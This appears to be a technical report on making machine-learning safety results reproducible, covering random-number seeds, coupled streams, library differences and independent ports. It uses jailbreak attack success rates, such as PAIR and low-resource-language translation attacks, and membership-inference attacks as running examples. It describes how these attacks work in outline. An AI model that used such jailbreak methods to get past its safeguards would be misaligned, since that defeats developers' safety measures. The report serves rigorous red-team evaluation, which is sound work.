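# Reproducing machine-learning safety results from research code: seeds, random-number streams and independent ports

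## What it means to reproduce a safety result

Reproducing a computational result means obtaining it again, either by running the original code or by writing new code that does the same job. Much of machine-learning safety research can be checked this way because its claims often rest on a number computed by a program, such as how often a model refuses a dangerous request or how much a defence helps. Many of these numbers concern *jailbreaks*, techniques for getting a language model (the kind of system behind chatbots) to answer a harmful request that its developer trained it to refuse.

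Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) report a typical safety result in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*. They tested PAIR against Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. PAIR is a jailbreak in which a second language model rewrites a request over several rounds, based on the target's replies. It succeeded on 69 of 100 harmful test requests, an attack success rate of 69%.

### What the 69% depends on

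The 69% depends on the test cases and the configuration as well as on the target model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. Maple and colleagues drew their 100 requests from the 400 in HarmBench, a public collection, in proportion to its seven categories of harm, and another hundred might have been easier or harder. The same attack with the same settings reached 75% on a different target, Qwen3-0.6B. According to Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, a target's configuration includes the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before the user's message), the temperature (how random its choice of words is) and the limit on the length of a reply.

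The attack consists of code and settings. A PAIR user must choose the model that does the rewriting, a template of instructions for that model, and the number of rounds. With the most successful of three templates, PAIR scored 24% after one round, 47% after two and 69% after three. The other two templates reached 53% and 55% after three rounds. Settings can even reverse the ranking of two attacks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared two other attacks on the model Vicuna-7B and found that one led 64% to 32%. When they changed the number and arrangement of attempts, the same attack trailed 16% to 66%.

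Chance affects the result because a language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without a jailbreak. With one reply per request, no request succeeded under their strictest check on that model, but with 100 replies per request, half of them succeeded at least once.

A safety result also depends on who or what judges success, and this choice can matter more than everything else. In one of the attacks that Nguyen and colleagues tried, a program translates the request into a language with little training data, such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic. A keyword check, which counts any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, found 144 successes in 150 cases (96.0%). A language model with written scoring instructions found 4 (2.7%). The team read the 50 final replies from Vicuna and found that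 31 merely translated the request back into English.

Software and hardware are the last items on the list. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, generates random numbers with one algorithm on a CPU and another on a GPU, so moving a script from one to the other can change every random choice in it.

### Seeds, states, streams and draws

A program gets its random numbers from a *pseudorandom number generator*, a deterministic algorithm that turns an internal state into a sequence of numbers that look random. The *state* is everything the generator holds at a given moment, and it determines all later output. Python's default generator is the Mersenne Twister, whose state is 624 32-bit integers plus an index, about 2.4 kilobytes. *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness* (Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes this generator in detail.

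Researchers usually set the generator's state indirectly, by supplying a *seed*, a short number such as 42 from which the library computes a starting state. A 32-bit seed can select at most about 4.3 billion starting states, a tiny fraction of the Mersenne Twister's possible states, and libraries differ in how they compute the state from the seed. Bertrand and colleagues therefore advise researchers to save the whole state.

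A *stream* is the sequence of numbers that a generator produces from one starting state. With seed 42, the original Mersenne Twister code produces a stream of fractions that begins 0.37454, 0.79654, 0.95071. A *draw* takes the next number from the stream and advances the generator, so the second draw returns 0.79654 no matter which part of the program makes it.

*Coupling* arises when two parts of a program draw from the same random-number stream, so that a change in one alters the numbers the other gets. Suppose a script draws once to pick a test request and again to pick the attack's starting point. If someone removes the first draw, the starting point now comes from the stream's first number, 0.37454, instead of its second, even though the attack code is unchanged.

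### Attack success rate, judge and harness

The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of test cases on which an attack achieves its stated goal, according to a stated judge. The *judge* is the rule, person or model that decides whether a response counts as a success. In the PAIR experiment the judge was a classifier released with HarmBench. Nguyen and colleagues write a common version of the rate as a formula, which in slightly simplified form is

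$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\,J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1 \text{ for some } t \le K\,\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of test requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request, $y_{it}$ is the model's reply to it on attempt $t$, and $K$ is the number of attempts allowed. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The formula counts each successful request once, so a request with one success in 90 attempts adds as much as a request with 90 successes.

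This makes $K$ part of the meaning of the rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p = 0.01$ that is 1% with one attempt and about 60% with 90. (PAIR's rounds are not independent, since each builds on the last, so the formula only illustrates the direction of the effect there.)

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the criterion it approximates. For a company's safety policy, the criterion would be an expert's ruling on whether a reply breaks the policy. Researchers seldom have that ruling for every reply, so they use a judge, which often approximates the ruling badly.

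The *harness* is the code that loads the test cases, queries the model, applies the judge and computes the score. A harness for the PAIR result would feed in the 100 requests, pass the replies to the classifier and divide the number of successes by 100.

### Ports and fidelity

A *port* is a new implementation of published code in another library, language or framework. The Mersenne Twister began as a program in C, and the version in NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, is a port of it. An *independent port* is one written by people or AI agents other than the original authors.

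Such ports also vary in how far they avoid the original authors' code, and their makers need to report how far they did. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes new versions of 30 published attacks, made with the help of a coding agent. The original authors had released code for 22 of the attacks, but the other eight had to be written from the text of their papers alone.

*Fidelity* is how closely a port matches the original in both its steps and its final score. A port of PAIR that took five rounds to reach 69%, when the original took three, would match the original's score but not its steps. Researchers can compare scores with a *parity experiment*, in which they run the original and the port several times each with the same model and settings.

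### Four checks

The check closest to the original experiment is to rerun the same code on the same machine, which the original team usually does itself. Bertrand and colleagues expect the two runs to match bit for bit because the computers are deterministic. PAIR would then succeed on the same 69 requests, with the same replies.

A rerun of the original code by other people on another computer is somewhat further from the original experiment. Computer-systems conferences organise such checks. Under the rules in sysartifacts' *Available Badges*, reviewers use the authors' code and data to try to obtain the main results, within an allowed tolerance, on the same or a comparable setup. Just getting the code to run can be hard. *What is Reproducibility in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research?* (Desai, Abdelhamid and Padalkar, 2024) reports that Collberg and Proebsting tried to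 execute the code behind 601 systems papers. They succeeded with 32.3% when time was short and they could not consult the authors, and with 54.0% when they had ample time and the authors' help. They checked only whether the code ran, not whether it reproduced the published results.

An independent port does without some or all of the original code. Desai and colleagues cite a study of this kind by Raff, who tried to reproduce 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 without using the authors' code, even where it existed. He succeeded with 63.5% of them.

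The check most distant from the original is a new experiment on the same claim, with new test cases or a new design. Nguyen and colleagues also ran PAIR, but they used 50 requests from a different collection, a different judge, and three parallel searches where Maple and colleagues used one. Their rate on Vicuna-7B was 34%. They state that they did not intend to match the scores in the original papers, and they were not trying to reproduce the 69% either. A new experiment can test a broader claim, for instance that PAIR gets past the safeguards of small open models.

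| Check | People | Code | Machine | Test cases and design | ACM's word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on the same machine | Original team | Original | Original | Original | Repeatability |
| Rerun elsewhere | Others | Original | Different | Original | Reproducibility |
| Independent port | Others | New, wholly or in part | Any | Original | Replicability, if the team borrows nothing |
| New experiment on the same claim | Usually others | New or reused | Any | New | No separate word |

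### The words for these checks

The last column uses the definitions of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. These definitions depend on *artifacts*, the digital objects that authors create for a study or that the experiment generates, such as scripts and datasets.

ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* defines repeatability as the same team obtaining the same measurement, to a stated precision, with the same setup over multiple trials. Under ACM's current definitions, given in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproducible if people outside the original team can obtain it again with the artifacts that the authors supply. It is replicable if they can obtain it with artifacts "which they develop completely independently", so a port that reuses the authors' judge does not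 meet the standard for replication. For its badges, ACM asks that results agree within a tolerance suited to the type of experiment, rather than exactly, and that any differences leave the paper's main claims intact.

Older papers need careful reading because different fields have used "reproduce" and "replicate" in opposite senses. The geophysicist Jon Claerbout, an early advocate of publishing code, used "reproducing" to mean running the same software on the same data. In what Plesser (2018) calls the Claerbout terminology in *Reproducibility vs. Replicability*, "replicating" means writing new software from the published description. In *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, Barba (2018) sorted about forty publications by how they used the terms. Claerbout's usage was more common, but a sizeable group reversed the two words. She traces the reversal to a 2009 paper by Drummond at a machine-learning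 workshop.

In 2020, after discussions with the US National Information Standards Organization, ACM swapped its 2016 definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability". A paper that earned a "Results Replicated" badge under the old rules therefore passed roughly the check that now earns "Results Reproduced". ACM has not changed the documents that were badged under the old rules.

Usage still varies despite the exchange. Desai and colleagues call a reimplementation "independent reproducibility", which ACM would call replicability. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) reserves replicability for studies that collect their own data, which is closest to the fourth check. Barba advises authors to define the words each time they write. From here on, this report uses repeatability, reproducibility and replicability with ACM's current meanings. It uses "reproduce"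 and "reproduction" for any of the four checks, and "rerun", "port" and "new experiment" to specify which one.

### Why safety results are awkward to check

Some safety results depend on models that a company hosts and can change or withdraw. *Jailbreak Foundry*, for example, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge in its standardised comparisons. Anyone repeating those comparisons later needs OpenAI to still offer the same model, because they cannot keep a copy of it.

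The judge is often a language model, which adds a second system to reproduce. StrongREJECT, a published method for scoring jailbreaks, includes written instructions and a judge that was tested for accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues gave the same instructions to a different model, Qwen3-30B, and note that the earlier accuracy tests do not carry over to it. Two teams that follow the same scoring instructions but use different judges can count successes differently.

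Mistakes in an attack also tend to make the target model or defence look safer than it is. Going by the figures from Maple and colleagues, a port of PAIR with a bug that stops it after the first round would score 24% on Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the full attack scores 69%. A researcher who had just added an ineffective defence to the model might credit the defence with the difference. The output may look normal, since a failed attack and a successful defence both appear as a refusal. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) screens for one form of this problem by removing attack prompts whose transformation came out invalid or incomplete and replacing them with valid ones.

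## How a shared random-number stream makes results depend on unrelated settings

When parts of a program share a random-number stream, an attack's success rate can change even if the attack, the target model and the seed stay the same. Code unrelated to the attack may shift its random draws, such as a logging option that samples a few replies to display, or a second model that the script loads but never uses.

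### One extra draw

NumPy's older interface, which scripts reach through functions such as `np.random.random()`, uses the Mersenne Twister. Bertrand and colleagues list the first five numbers it returns with seed 42: 0.37454, 0.95071, 0.73199, 0.59866 and 0.15602. (NumPy combines two of the generator's outputs into each fraction, which is why 0.79654, the second number from the original C code, is missing.)

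Suppose a toy attack takes one draw per prompt and succeeds when the draw exceeds 0.5. The script also has an unrelated option that takes one draw before the first prompt. With the option on, each prompt gets the number that would otherwise have gone to the next prompt.

| Prompt | Draw with option off | Result | Draw with option on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37454 | Failure | 0.95071 | Success |
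| 2 | 0.95071 | Success | 0.73199 | Success |
| 3 | 0.73199 | Success | 0.59866 | Success |
| 4 | 0.59866 | Success | 0.15602 | Failure |

If the test has only the first three prompts, the attack succeeds on 2 of 3 with the option off and 3 of 3 with it on. If the test has all four, the attack succeeds on 3 of 4 either way, but turning the option on makes prompt 1 succeed and prompt 4 fail. Someone who compared only the totals would conclude that the option changed nothing, even though a different set of prompts got past the model in each run.

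The toy attack understates the problem in one respect. Its two runs share all but one of their draws, so the total can change by at most one. Prompts in a real test differ in difficulty, so the order of the draws matters too. Suppose the three prompts need draws above 0.3, 0.9 and 0.7. Then all three succeed with the option off, but only the first succeeds with it on.

Real attacks also use different numbers of draws for different prompts. For example, a random search that stops at its first success uses few draws on an easy prompt and many on a hard one. If the prompts share a stream, removing one from the test set can therefore change the draws for every later prompt.

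### Global generators

A *global generator* is a random-number generator that a library creates for the whole program and uses whenever the caller does not supply another. Python, NumPy and PyTorch each have one, and PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018) gives a separate command to seed each: `random.seed(0)`, `np.random.seed(0)` and `torch.manual_seed(0)`. Any library the script imports can also draw from these generators, so the researcher who writes the attack may not know everything that advances their streams.

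Some functions draw random numbers even though their purpose doesn't suggest it. One example from PyTorch's documentation is `torch.svd_lowrank`, which approximately factorises a matrix. Calling it twice in a row with the same matrix can return different results, and each call also changes the random numbers that the rest of the script gets.

Building a neural network takes draws as well, because its weights usually start at random values. In the PyTorch forum thread *Weird behavior of torch seed*, a user describes training two models one after the other and getting exactly the same accuracy. When the user added a line between the two runs to build another model, which was never used, the accuracies no longer matched. `torch.initial_seed()` printed 0 before and after the new line because it returns the seed the generator started from, regardless of how far the generator has advanced. Resetting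 the seed to 0 just before the second training run restored the expected result.

A reply in the thread shows the effect in a few lines of code. With seed 2809, PyTorch's first three normally distributed numbers are −2.0748, 0.8152 and −1.1281, and the next three are 0.8386, −0.4471 and −0.5538. If the script creates one tiny layer after the first three numbers, the next three become 0.8386, 0.2195 and 1.3188. The 0.8386 is unchanged, probably because PyTorch computes these numbers in pairs and had already computed this one before the script created the layer. A researcher who compared only the first number after the new layer would miss the change.

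### Loops, batches and workers

Many scripts set the seed once and then run several experiments in a loop. Suppose three experiments, A, B and C, each run the toy attack on two prompts. Together they use the first six numbers in the stream, the sixth of which is 0.15599. A succeeds on 1 of 2 prompts, B on 2 of 2 and C on none. If the researcher skips A because its result is already on disk, B gets the draws A would have used and succeeds on only 1 of 2, while C gets the draws B used before and succeeds on 2 of 2.

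If a script crashes during the seventh of ten repetitions and the researcher restarts it there with the original seed, the seventh repetition gets the same draws as the first. The ten results then reuse some draws, but the researcher may treat them as ten independent measurements.

Batch size, the number of cases that a program processes together, usually affects only speed and memory use. But it also changes which random numbers each case gets if the program draws some numbers per batch and others per case. Suppose the toy script draws one number at the start of each batch, perhaps to choose the wording of an instruction, and then one for each prompt. With all three prompts in a single batch, the prompts get 0.95071, 0.73199 and 0.59866, and all succeed. With a batch size of one, they get 0.95071, 0.59866 and 0.15599, and the third fails.

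The number of *workers*, processes that prepare data in parallel, can have a similar effect. PyTorch's data loader seeds each worker with a base seed plus the worker's number, as a participant explains in the forum thread *Does __getitem__ of dataloader reset random seed?*. The loader assigns batches to workers in turn, so the third batch goes to the first worker if there are two workers, but to the third if there are four. The images in that batch therefore get random numbers from a different stream, even if the base seed is the same.

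NumPy's global generator caused a worse problem in these workers. On Linux, a program commonly creates a worker by copying the main process, including the current state of NumPy's generator. Unless someone reseeds the copies, they all produce the same numbers. If two workers both start with seed 42, each draws 0.37454 for its first item and 0.95071 for its second. In the thread *DataLoader workers generate the same random augmentations*, a user illustrates the problem with a short class that draws an integer from 0 to 9 and prints it next to the worker's process number. An *augmentation* is a random change to a training example, such as cropping or flipping an image. It is meant to make the training data more varied, and duplicate draws reduce that variety.

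The bug was common in public projects that defined their own dataset and used NumPy's generator with several loading processes. A programmer whose analysis appeared in PyCoder's Weekly searched for such projects and found the bug in more than 95% of those that could be analysed, including PyTorch's official tutorial and code from OpenAI and NVIDIA. That percentage does not apply to PyTorch projects in general. Since version 1.9, released in 2021, PyTorch has seeded NumPy's global generator separately in each worker. The bug can still occur in older installations, in home-made worker pools, and in code that creates its own NumPy generator before the program copies the process.

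### A library that reseeds its caller

A library can also reset a global generator that the script was already using. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does this with one setting that researchers have good reason to choose.

According to vLLM's documentation page *Reproducibility*, the `seed` parameter defaults to 0 in V1, the newer version of vLLM's engine. vLLM uses it to seed the Python, NumPy and PyTorch generators in each worker. The workers normally run in their own processes, so the generators in the researcher's script keep their state. For repeatable results when running a fixed set of prompts, the page suggests setting `VLLM_ENABLE_V1_MULTIPROCESSING=0`, which makes the order of processing deterministic. The workers then share a process with the researcher's script, so vLLM resets the script's generators too, as the page warns.

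An example script from vLLM turns off multiprocessing, loads a small model with seed 42, generates replies to four prompts and then draws a random integer from 0 to 100 using Python's generator. The integer is the same on every run, although the script never seeds that generator directly.

Suppose a safety researcher wants ten different random samples of 100 prompts. The script seeds Python's generator with the run number, from 1 to 10, then loads the model with the default seed and picks the prompts. With multiprocessing off, all ten runs pick the same 100 prompts. The ten scores will look stable, and the researcher may take this as evidence that the choice of prompts makes little difference. Picking the prompts before loading the model would give ten different samples.

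The vLLM developer WoosukKwon (2025) explains that the older engine left the seed unset by default because its main worker shared a process with the user, so any fixed seed would have affected the user's own code. In the newer engine, V1, unset seeds made workers serving the same model choose different words. This broke features that need the workers to agree, such as speculative decoding, a technique for generating text faster. WoosukKwon therefore changed the default to 0 and noted that the first few outputs could now be the same from run to run. Anyone who repeats a vLLM experiment to see how much its replies vary should pass a different seed each time.

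### The training split in LiRA

Coupling can also affect which data a model trains on. LiRA is a *membership-inference attack*, an attempt to tell whether a particular example was in a model's training data. The attacker trains many *shadow models* on different subsets of a dataset, then compares those trained on the example with those that were not.

Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, used 256 shadow models for each benchmark. For a standard image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, training them took about 29 hours on one graphics card. Their code lets users split the training across machines, for example by training models 0 to 63 on the first. According to the instructions, every machine must use the first machine's `keep_indices.npy` file, which fixes the training subset for each model.

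A program that recalculates the training split can make one model's training data depend on how many models there are. Suppose a program wants each example to appear in exactly half of the models. For each example, it draws one random number per model and gives the example to the half with the lowest numbers. With four models and seed 42, the numbers for one example are 0.37454, 0.95071, 0.73199 and 0.59866, so the first and fourth models train on it. With six models, the program also draws 0.15602 and 0.15599, so the example goes to the first, fifth and sixth models. The fourth model loses the example, although its number and the seed are unchanged. Separate random-number streams would not prevent this, because the balancing rule compares all the models. The remedy is to calculate the split once and save it in a shared file, as Jebreel and colleagues do.

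In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and colleagues compared runs with 12 seeds and four variations in the set-up. They found that when the attack allowed very few false alarms, the set of examples flagged as training data reproduced poorly across runs, though rankings of the examples by how exposed they were were more consistent. The team varied the seeds deliberately, so this was not a coupling error. But a list of flagged examples from one run is still weak evidence about those particular examples, even if the attack's overall score hardly changes between runs.

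### How coupling distorts a result

The simpler harm is that changing an unrelated setting can shift a single run's score by an arbitrary amount. A rate of 69% on 100 prompts, such as the PAIR result described earlier, has a standard error of up to about 4.6 percentage points if the prompts succeed or fail independently. Two runs with unrelated draws would then typically differ by around 6.5 points, even with the same attack. A colleague who adds a progress display to the script and gets 63% may spend days looking for a bug in the attack, even if nothing is broken and the new score is as valid as the old one.

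Training can also add variation. Bertrand and colleagues cite an experiment by David Picard, who trained the same model repeatedly and changed only the seed. In the worst case, the accuracies differed by nearly 2%, more than many of the improvements papers report.

The harm is more serious in an *ablation*, an experiment that switches one component on or off to measure its effect. Let $r_0$ be the success rate with the component off and $r_1$ the rate with it on. The attack uses draws $u$ in the first run and, because of coupling, different draws $u'$ in the second. The researcher measures

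$$r_1(u') - r_0(u) = \big[r_1(u') - r_0(u')\big] + \big[r_0(u') - r_0(u)\big]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the component for a given set of draws. The second is the effect of changing the draws, which would remain even if the component did nothing. In the toy example with three prompts, the first bracket is zero and the second is one third.

A defence might randomly alter some characters in each prompt before the model reads it. If the defence and the attack share a random-number stream, turning on the defence also changes the attack's random choices. A five-point drop in the attack's success rate could then come from the defence or from unlucky draws for the attack. The researcher may believe that using the same seed in both runs rules out unlucky draws, but it doesn't. Rerunning the two scripts won't expose the error, because the same seeds reproduce the same difference.

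Epidemic modellers have studied this problem closely. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) considers a simulation of individual people with and without a vaccination programme. The programme adds one draw for each vaccinated person, to decide whether the vaccine works, and this shifts every later draw from the central generator. Whether two people meet at a given time can then change for reasons unrelated to vaccination. The modellers want matching events to use matching random numbers, so that the difference between the two simulations reflects the vaccine.

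### When averaging over seeds helps

Researchers usually deal with random variation by running the experiment with many seeds and averaging the results. This removes the distortion from a simple shift in the stream, provided that each seed gives an independent run and the extra draw does not change the probability of any outcome. The second bracket in the equation is then positive for some seeds and negative for others, so its average approaches zero. With the 4.6-point standard error above, the typical gap between two averages falls from 6.5 points with one seed to about 2.1 with ten and 0.65 with a hundred. When an attack takes hours per run, separating the streams takes less computing time than running many seeds. Researchers still need several seeds, because a component might help with one set of draws and not with others.

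Averaging over seeds does not help when the fault is present in every run. If eight workers start with the same NumPy state, they draw the same random values for their augmentations, so each value appears eight times whatever the seed. The average over a thousand seeds would be a precise estimate for an unintended training procedure. It would also change with the number of workers, since a single worker would produce no such duplicates.

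It also fails when runs with different seeds share draws. In the vLLM example, ten seeds gave ten copies of one sample. The problem is less obvious when a script seeds each worker with the run's seed plus the worker's number. Ten runs with seeds 0 to 9 and four workers each then have 13 distinct streams instead of 40, because the sums only range from 0 to 12. For example, worker 1 in run 0 draws the same numbers as worker 0 in run 1. Because the runs are related, the usual formula for the standard error will make the average look more certain than it is.

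In *A K-Means, Ward and DBSCAN Repeatability Study*, Bertrand, Mephu Nguifo and colleagues (2025) warn against repeating experiments without managing parallel sources of randomness. They say this practice is common and leads many scientists to publish biased statistics, but their own experiments examine repeatability in clustering algorithms and do not measure how often this happens.

Finally, averages cannot show whether a defence blocked the particular prompts that succeeded without it. That comparison requires either matching random draws for each prompt in the runs with and without the defence, or enough runs to estimate each prompt's success rate separately.

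### Giving each purpose its own stream

The basic remedy is to create a separate generator for each purpose and pass it to the code that needs it. NumPy's newer interface has a class called `SeedSequence` for this. Its `spawn` method turns one seed into several that lead to streams with no practical relation to each other:

```python
import numpy as np

root = np.random.SeedSequence(42)
choice_seed, attack_seed, defence_seed = root.spawn(3)

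choice_rng = np.random.default_rng(choice_seed)
attack_rng = np.random.default_rng(attack_seed)
defence_rng = np.random.default_rng(defence_seed)
```

The defence can now take any number of draws from `defence_rng` without affecting `attack_rng`. `SeedSequence` also mixes its inputs, so `SeedSequence([run, worker])` avoids the overlap that comes from adding the two numbers. But `spawn` assigns seeds in order, so inserting a new purpose at the front of the list changes the seed of every other purpose. New purposes should therefore go at the end.

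Separate streams also make faults easier to find. Bertrand and colleagues imagine a researcher whose training runs reach accuracies between 91% and 94%, except for one that reaches 74%. The order of the data, the initial weights or the random disabling of parts of the network during training could have caused the low score. If each has its own generator, the researcher can change one and hold the other two fixed. With a single stream, changing one can also change the others.

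A function should receive its generator as an argument. In JAX Privacy's *Source code for jax_privacy.batch_selection*, the function that randomly assigns training examples to groups takes a NumPy generator as an argument, so a reader can see where the numbers come from. This only keeps functions independent if callers pass different generators for different purposes, because when two functions share a generator object, how many numbers one draws affects which numbers the other gets.

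PyTorch accepts a generator in many of its functions, including the data loader. Its recommended set-up gives the loader its own `torch.Generator` and supplies a function, `worker_init_fn`, that seeds NumPy and Python in each worker from that worker's PyTorch seed. Ordinary layers still take their initial weights from the global generator. A script can contain this by building the model inside `torch.random.fork_rng()`, which restores the previous state afterwards:

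```python
with torch.random.fork_rng():
    torch.manual_seed(7)
    model = make_model()
```

With this change, the unused model in the forum thread would not have affected the training run that followed. For Python's own generator, `rng = random.Random(42)` creates a separate object that vLLM does not reset.

JAX, another machine-learning library, makes programs handle random state explicitly. A program passes a *key* to each random function, and the function returns the same numbers every time it receives that key. To get different numbers, the program derives new keys:

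```python
key = jax.random.key(42)
choice_key, attack_key = jax.random.split(key)
prompt_key = jax.random.fold_in(attack_key, prompt_id)
start = jax.random.uniform(prompt_key)
```

In JAX, `split` produces keys for separate purposes, and `fold_in` combines a key with a number, here the prompt's identifier. Because there is no hidden stream to advance, an extra random call elsewhere cannot change these draws. The main risk is using the same key twice and getting identical numbers where the experiment needs independent ones. In older releases, requesting three keys from `split` instead of two also changes the first two. Using `fold_in` avoids this problem.

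### Deriving streams from names

A program can go further and calculate each seed from a name. Starsim, a toolkit for simulating disease, gives every random decision its own stream. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) describes how Starsim hashes the decision's name into a fixed number and adds that number to the user's seed. Two simulations with the same user seed therefore use the same starting point for deciding who gets infected, even if only one includes vaccination or the programmer lists the decisions in a different order.

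Bennett (2025), in *The TELOS Collaboration Approach to Reproducibility and Open Science*, sets a similar rule for a group of particle physicists. Each step of an analysis must set its own seed, because the software that manages the steps may run them in any order that their inputs permit. The recommended seed is a hash of the dataset's name. Different datasets then get different random numbers, and readers have no reason to wonder whether someone picked the seed for the result it gave. (Bennett's sample function stores the hash under one variable name and reads it under another, so it needs a small correction before it will run.)

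*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence (2026)*, a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, used named random-number streams under the single seed 20260922 to assign documents to experimental groups and to choose where copies of them would appear. The later statistical analyses had their own fixed seeds, so changing the number of resamples in the analysis cannot change how documents were assigned.

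Even when each purpose has its own random-number stream, test cases that share a stream can still affect one another. If the attack draws an extra number on prompt 3, prompt 4 gets different numbers. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* proposes that simulations derive each random number from the identity of an event, such as a contact between two particular people at a particular time. An evaluation can similarly derive its random numbers from the experiment, the item and the purpose.

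*Counter-based* generators suit this approach. They calculate each output directly from a key and a position number, so a program can jump to any point without producing the earlier numbers. Philox is a common example. Bertrand and colleagues explain that a program can create separate streams by giving each a different key, or by dividing the range of positions under one key into blocks. The following function uses the first method:

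```python
import hashlib, json
import numpy as np

def rng_for(seed, experiment, item, purpose):
    label = json.dumps([seed, experiment, item, purpose])
    digest = hashlib.sha256(label.encode("utf8")).digest()
    key = int.from_bytes(digest[:16], "big")
    return np.random.Generator(np.random.Philox(key=key))

rng = rng_for(42, "pair-test", "prompt-017", "attack-start")
```

The numbers for prompt 17 now stay the same if someone removes prompt 3, changes the batch size, uses more workers or resumes after a crash. Each prompt needs a permanent identifier, because its position in the list changes when someone removes an earlier prompt. Each attempt needs an identifier too, because calling the function twice with the same label restarts the same stream. Python's built-in `hash` function is unsuitable for the label because, by default, it gives different values for the same text each time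 Python starts.

The contents of the label determine which runs share random draws. If the label includes the experiment name, the attack gets unrelated numbers in the two halves of an ablation unless both halves use the same name. A shared name gives the attack the same numbers for the same prompt, which can make a paired comparison more precise.

NumPy's `default_rng` uses the PCG64 generator, and Starsim uses a variant of it. Bertrand and colleagues consider the PCG family unsuitable for parallel experiments that need many independent streams, and also cite failures in its extensions. Researchers who share that concern can pass a `SeedSequence` to Philox instead. For a script with a handful of streams, coupling through a shared stream is probably a greater danger than the choice of generator.

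### The irrelevant-change test

Researchers can test for coupling by changing something that should not matter and requiring identical output. The most direct version adds one unused draw from each global generator just before the attack starts:

```python
def test_extra_draw():
    normal = run_attack(seed=42, extra_draws=0)
    shifted = run_attack(seed=42, extra_draws=1)
    assert normal.per_prompt == shifted.per_prompt
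```

If the two results differ, something in the attack still depends on a global generator. The same test works with other changes, such as building an unused model, turning on logging, skipping an earlier experiment, reversing the order of the prompts or doubling the number of workers. The reply in the PyTorch forum amounts to such a test, with the tiny layer as the irrelevant change.

The comparison has to check each prompt separately. In the four-prompt example, a test that compared only the totals would have passed, because both were 3 of 4. The comparison should also continue past the first random number, which was still 0.8386 after the new layer was added. Ideally, the program records random choices, such as the attack's starting points, as well as the final verdicts. A changed starting point sometimes leads to the same verdict, so a comparison of verdicts alone would miss the coupling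 until it affected another prompt.

Recording the choices also helps when the output cannot match exactly. A different batch size can alter the rounding in a model's arithmetic and change its reply even if every draw is the same. If the recorded choices match but the replies differ, the random-number streams are probably not the cause. Bennett makes a similar allowance in the TELOS rules, under which an analysis should give bit-for-bit identical output on the same platform with the same parallel settings, but elsewhere only has to agree to well within the statistical error.

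A researcher can find the component responsible by saving the generator's state before a suspect line and comparing it with the state afterwards. In PyTorch, `torch.get_rng_state()` returns the state, and a difference means the line drew random numbers or reset the generator. The forum user's check with `torch.initial_seed()` could not have revealed this.

A second test should change the seed and require the random choices to differ. A script that always picks the same 100 prompts passes every test that changes only an unrelated setting. The vLLM script would behave this way with multiprocessing off, and only a run with a new seed would reveal the problem.

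## Why the same seed gives different numbers in different libraries

Separate streams keep a script's random numbers from changing when an unrelated setting changes, but a port usually uses another library, where the same seed can produce different numbers. Bertrand and colleagues seeded several versions of the Mersenne Twister with 42 and drew a fraction between 0 and 1 from each. The original C program and NumPy's older interface returned 0.37454. Python's `random` module returned 0.63943, NumPy's newer interface 0.54199 and PyTorch 0.88227. In the toy attack described earlier, which succeeds when a draw exceeds 0.5, the first prompt would fail with the C program or NumPy's older interface and succeed with the other three.

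### From a seed to a choice

A library takes several steps to get from a seed to a random choice. It first computes a starting state from the seed. The generator then turns that state into raw integers called *words*, usually of 32 bits each. The library converts the words into fractions or into integers within a range, and a function uses those numbers to pick an item or shuffle a list. Two libraries can both use the Mersenne Twister and still differ at any of these steps.

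Python already differs from the original program at the first step. The original's simple seeding routine stores the seed as the first word of the state and computes each later word from the one before. CPython, the standard version of Python, uses a second routine from the same C program. According to the copy of its C source hosted by Chromium, this routine first fills the state from the fixed number 19650218 and then mixes in the seed. Both routines are valid, but they produce different states from the seed 42.

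Functions that start from the same state can still return different numbers because of the conversion step. Suppose a script picks one of ten prompts, numbered 0 to 9, five times. The table shows each function's picks, derived from its source code, starting from the state that the original program computes from seed 42.

| Function | Prompts picked | Words used |
|---|---|---|
| Python's `random.choice` | 5, 2, 9, 9, 2 | 9 |
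| Python's `random.choices` | 3, 9, 7, 5, 1 | 10 |
| PyTorch's `torch.randint` on a CPU | 2, 7, 6, 4, 6 | 5 |

`random.choice` takes the top four bits of a word as a number from 0 to 15, and repeats this with the next word if the number is 10 or more. This method is called *rejection sampling*. `random.choices` makes a fraction from two words, multiplies it by ten and rounds down. PyTorch divides one word by ten and keeps the remainder.

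Rejection sampling gives every item exactly the same chance, provided that the words are uniform. The other methods are biased when the number of possible words is not a multiple of the number of items. The bias is tiny for ten prompts but grows with the range. Python's integer functions once used the multiply-and-round method too. Dickinson (2010) proposed a patch on Python's bug tracker to remove the bias from `randrange`, and a documentation change hosted by Nexedi dates the new method to Python 3.2. The same seed can therefore give different integers in Python 3.1 and 3.2, even though the generator is the same.

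Rejection sampling uses an unpredictable number of words per call. In the table, `random.choice` used three words for its second pick and one for its fifth. If a port uses a method that always takes one word, the two programs will soon be reading from different positions in the random-number stream.

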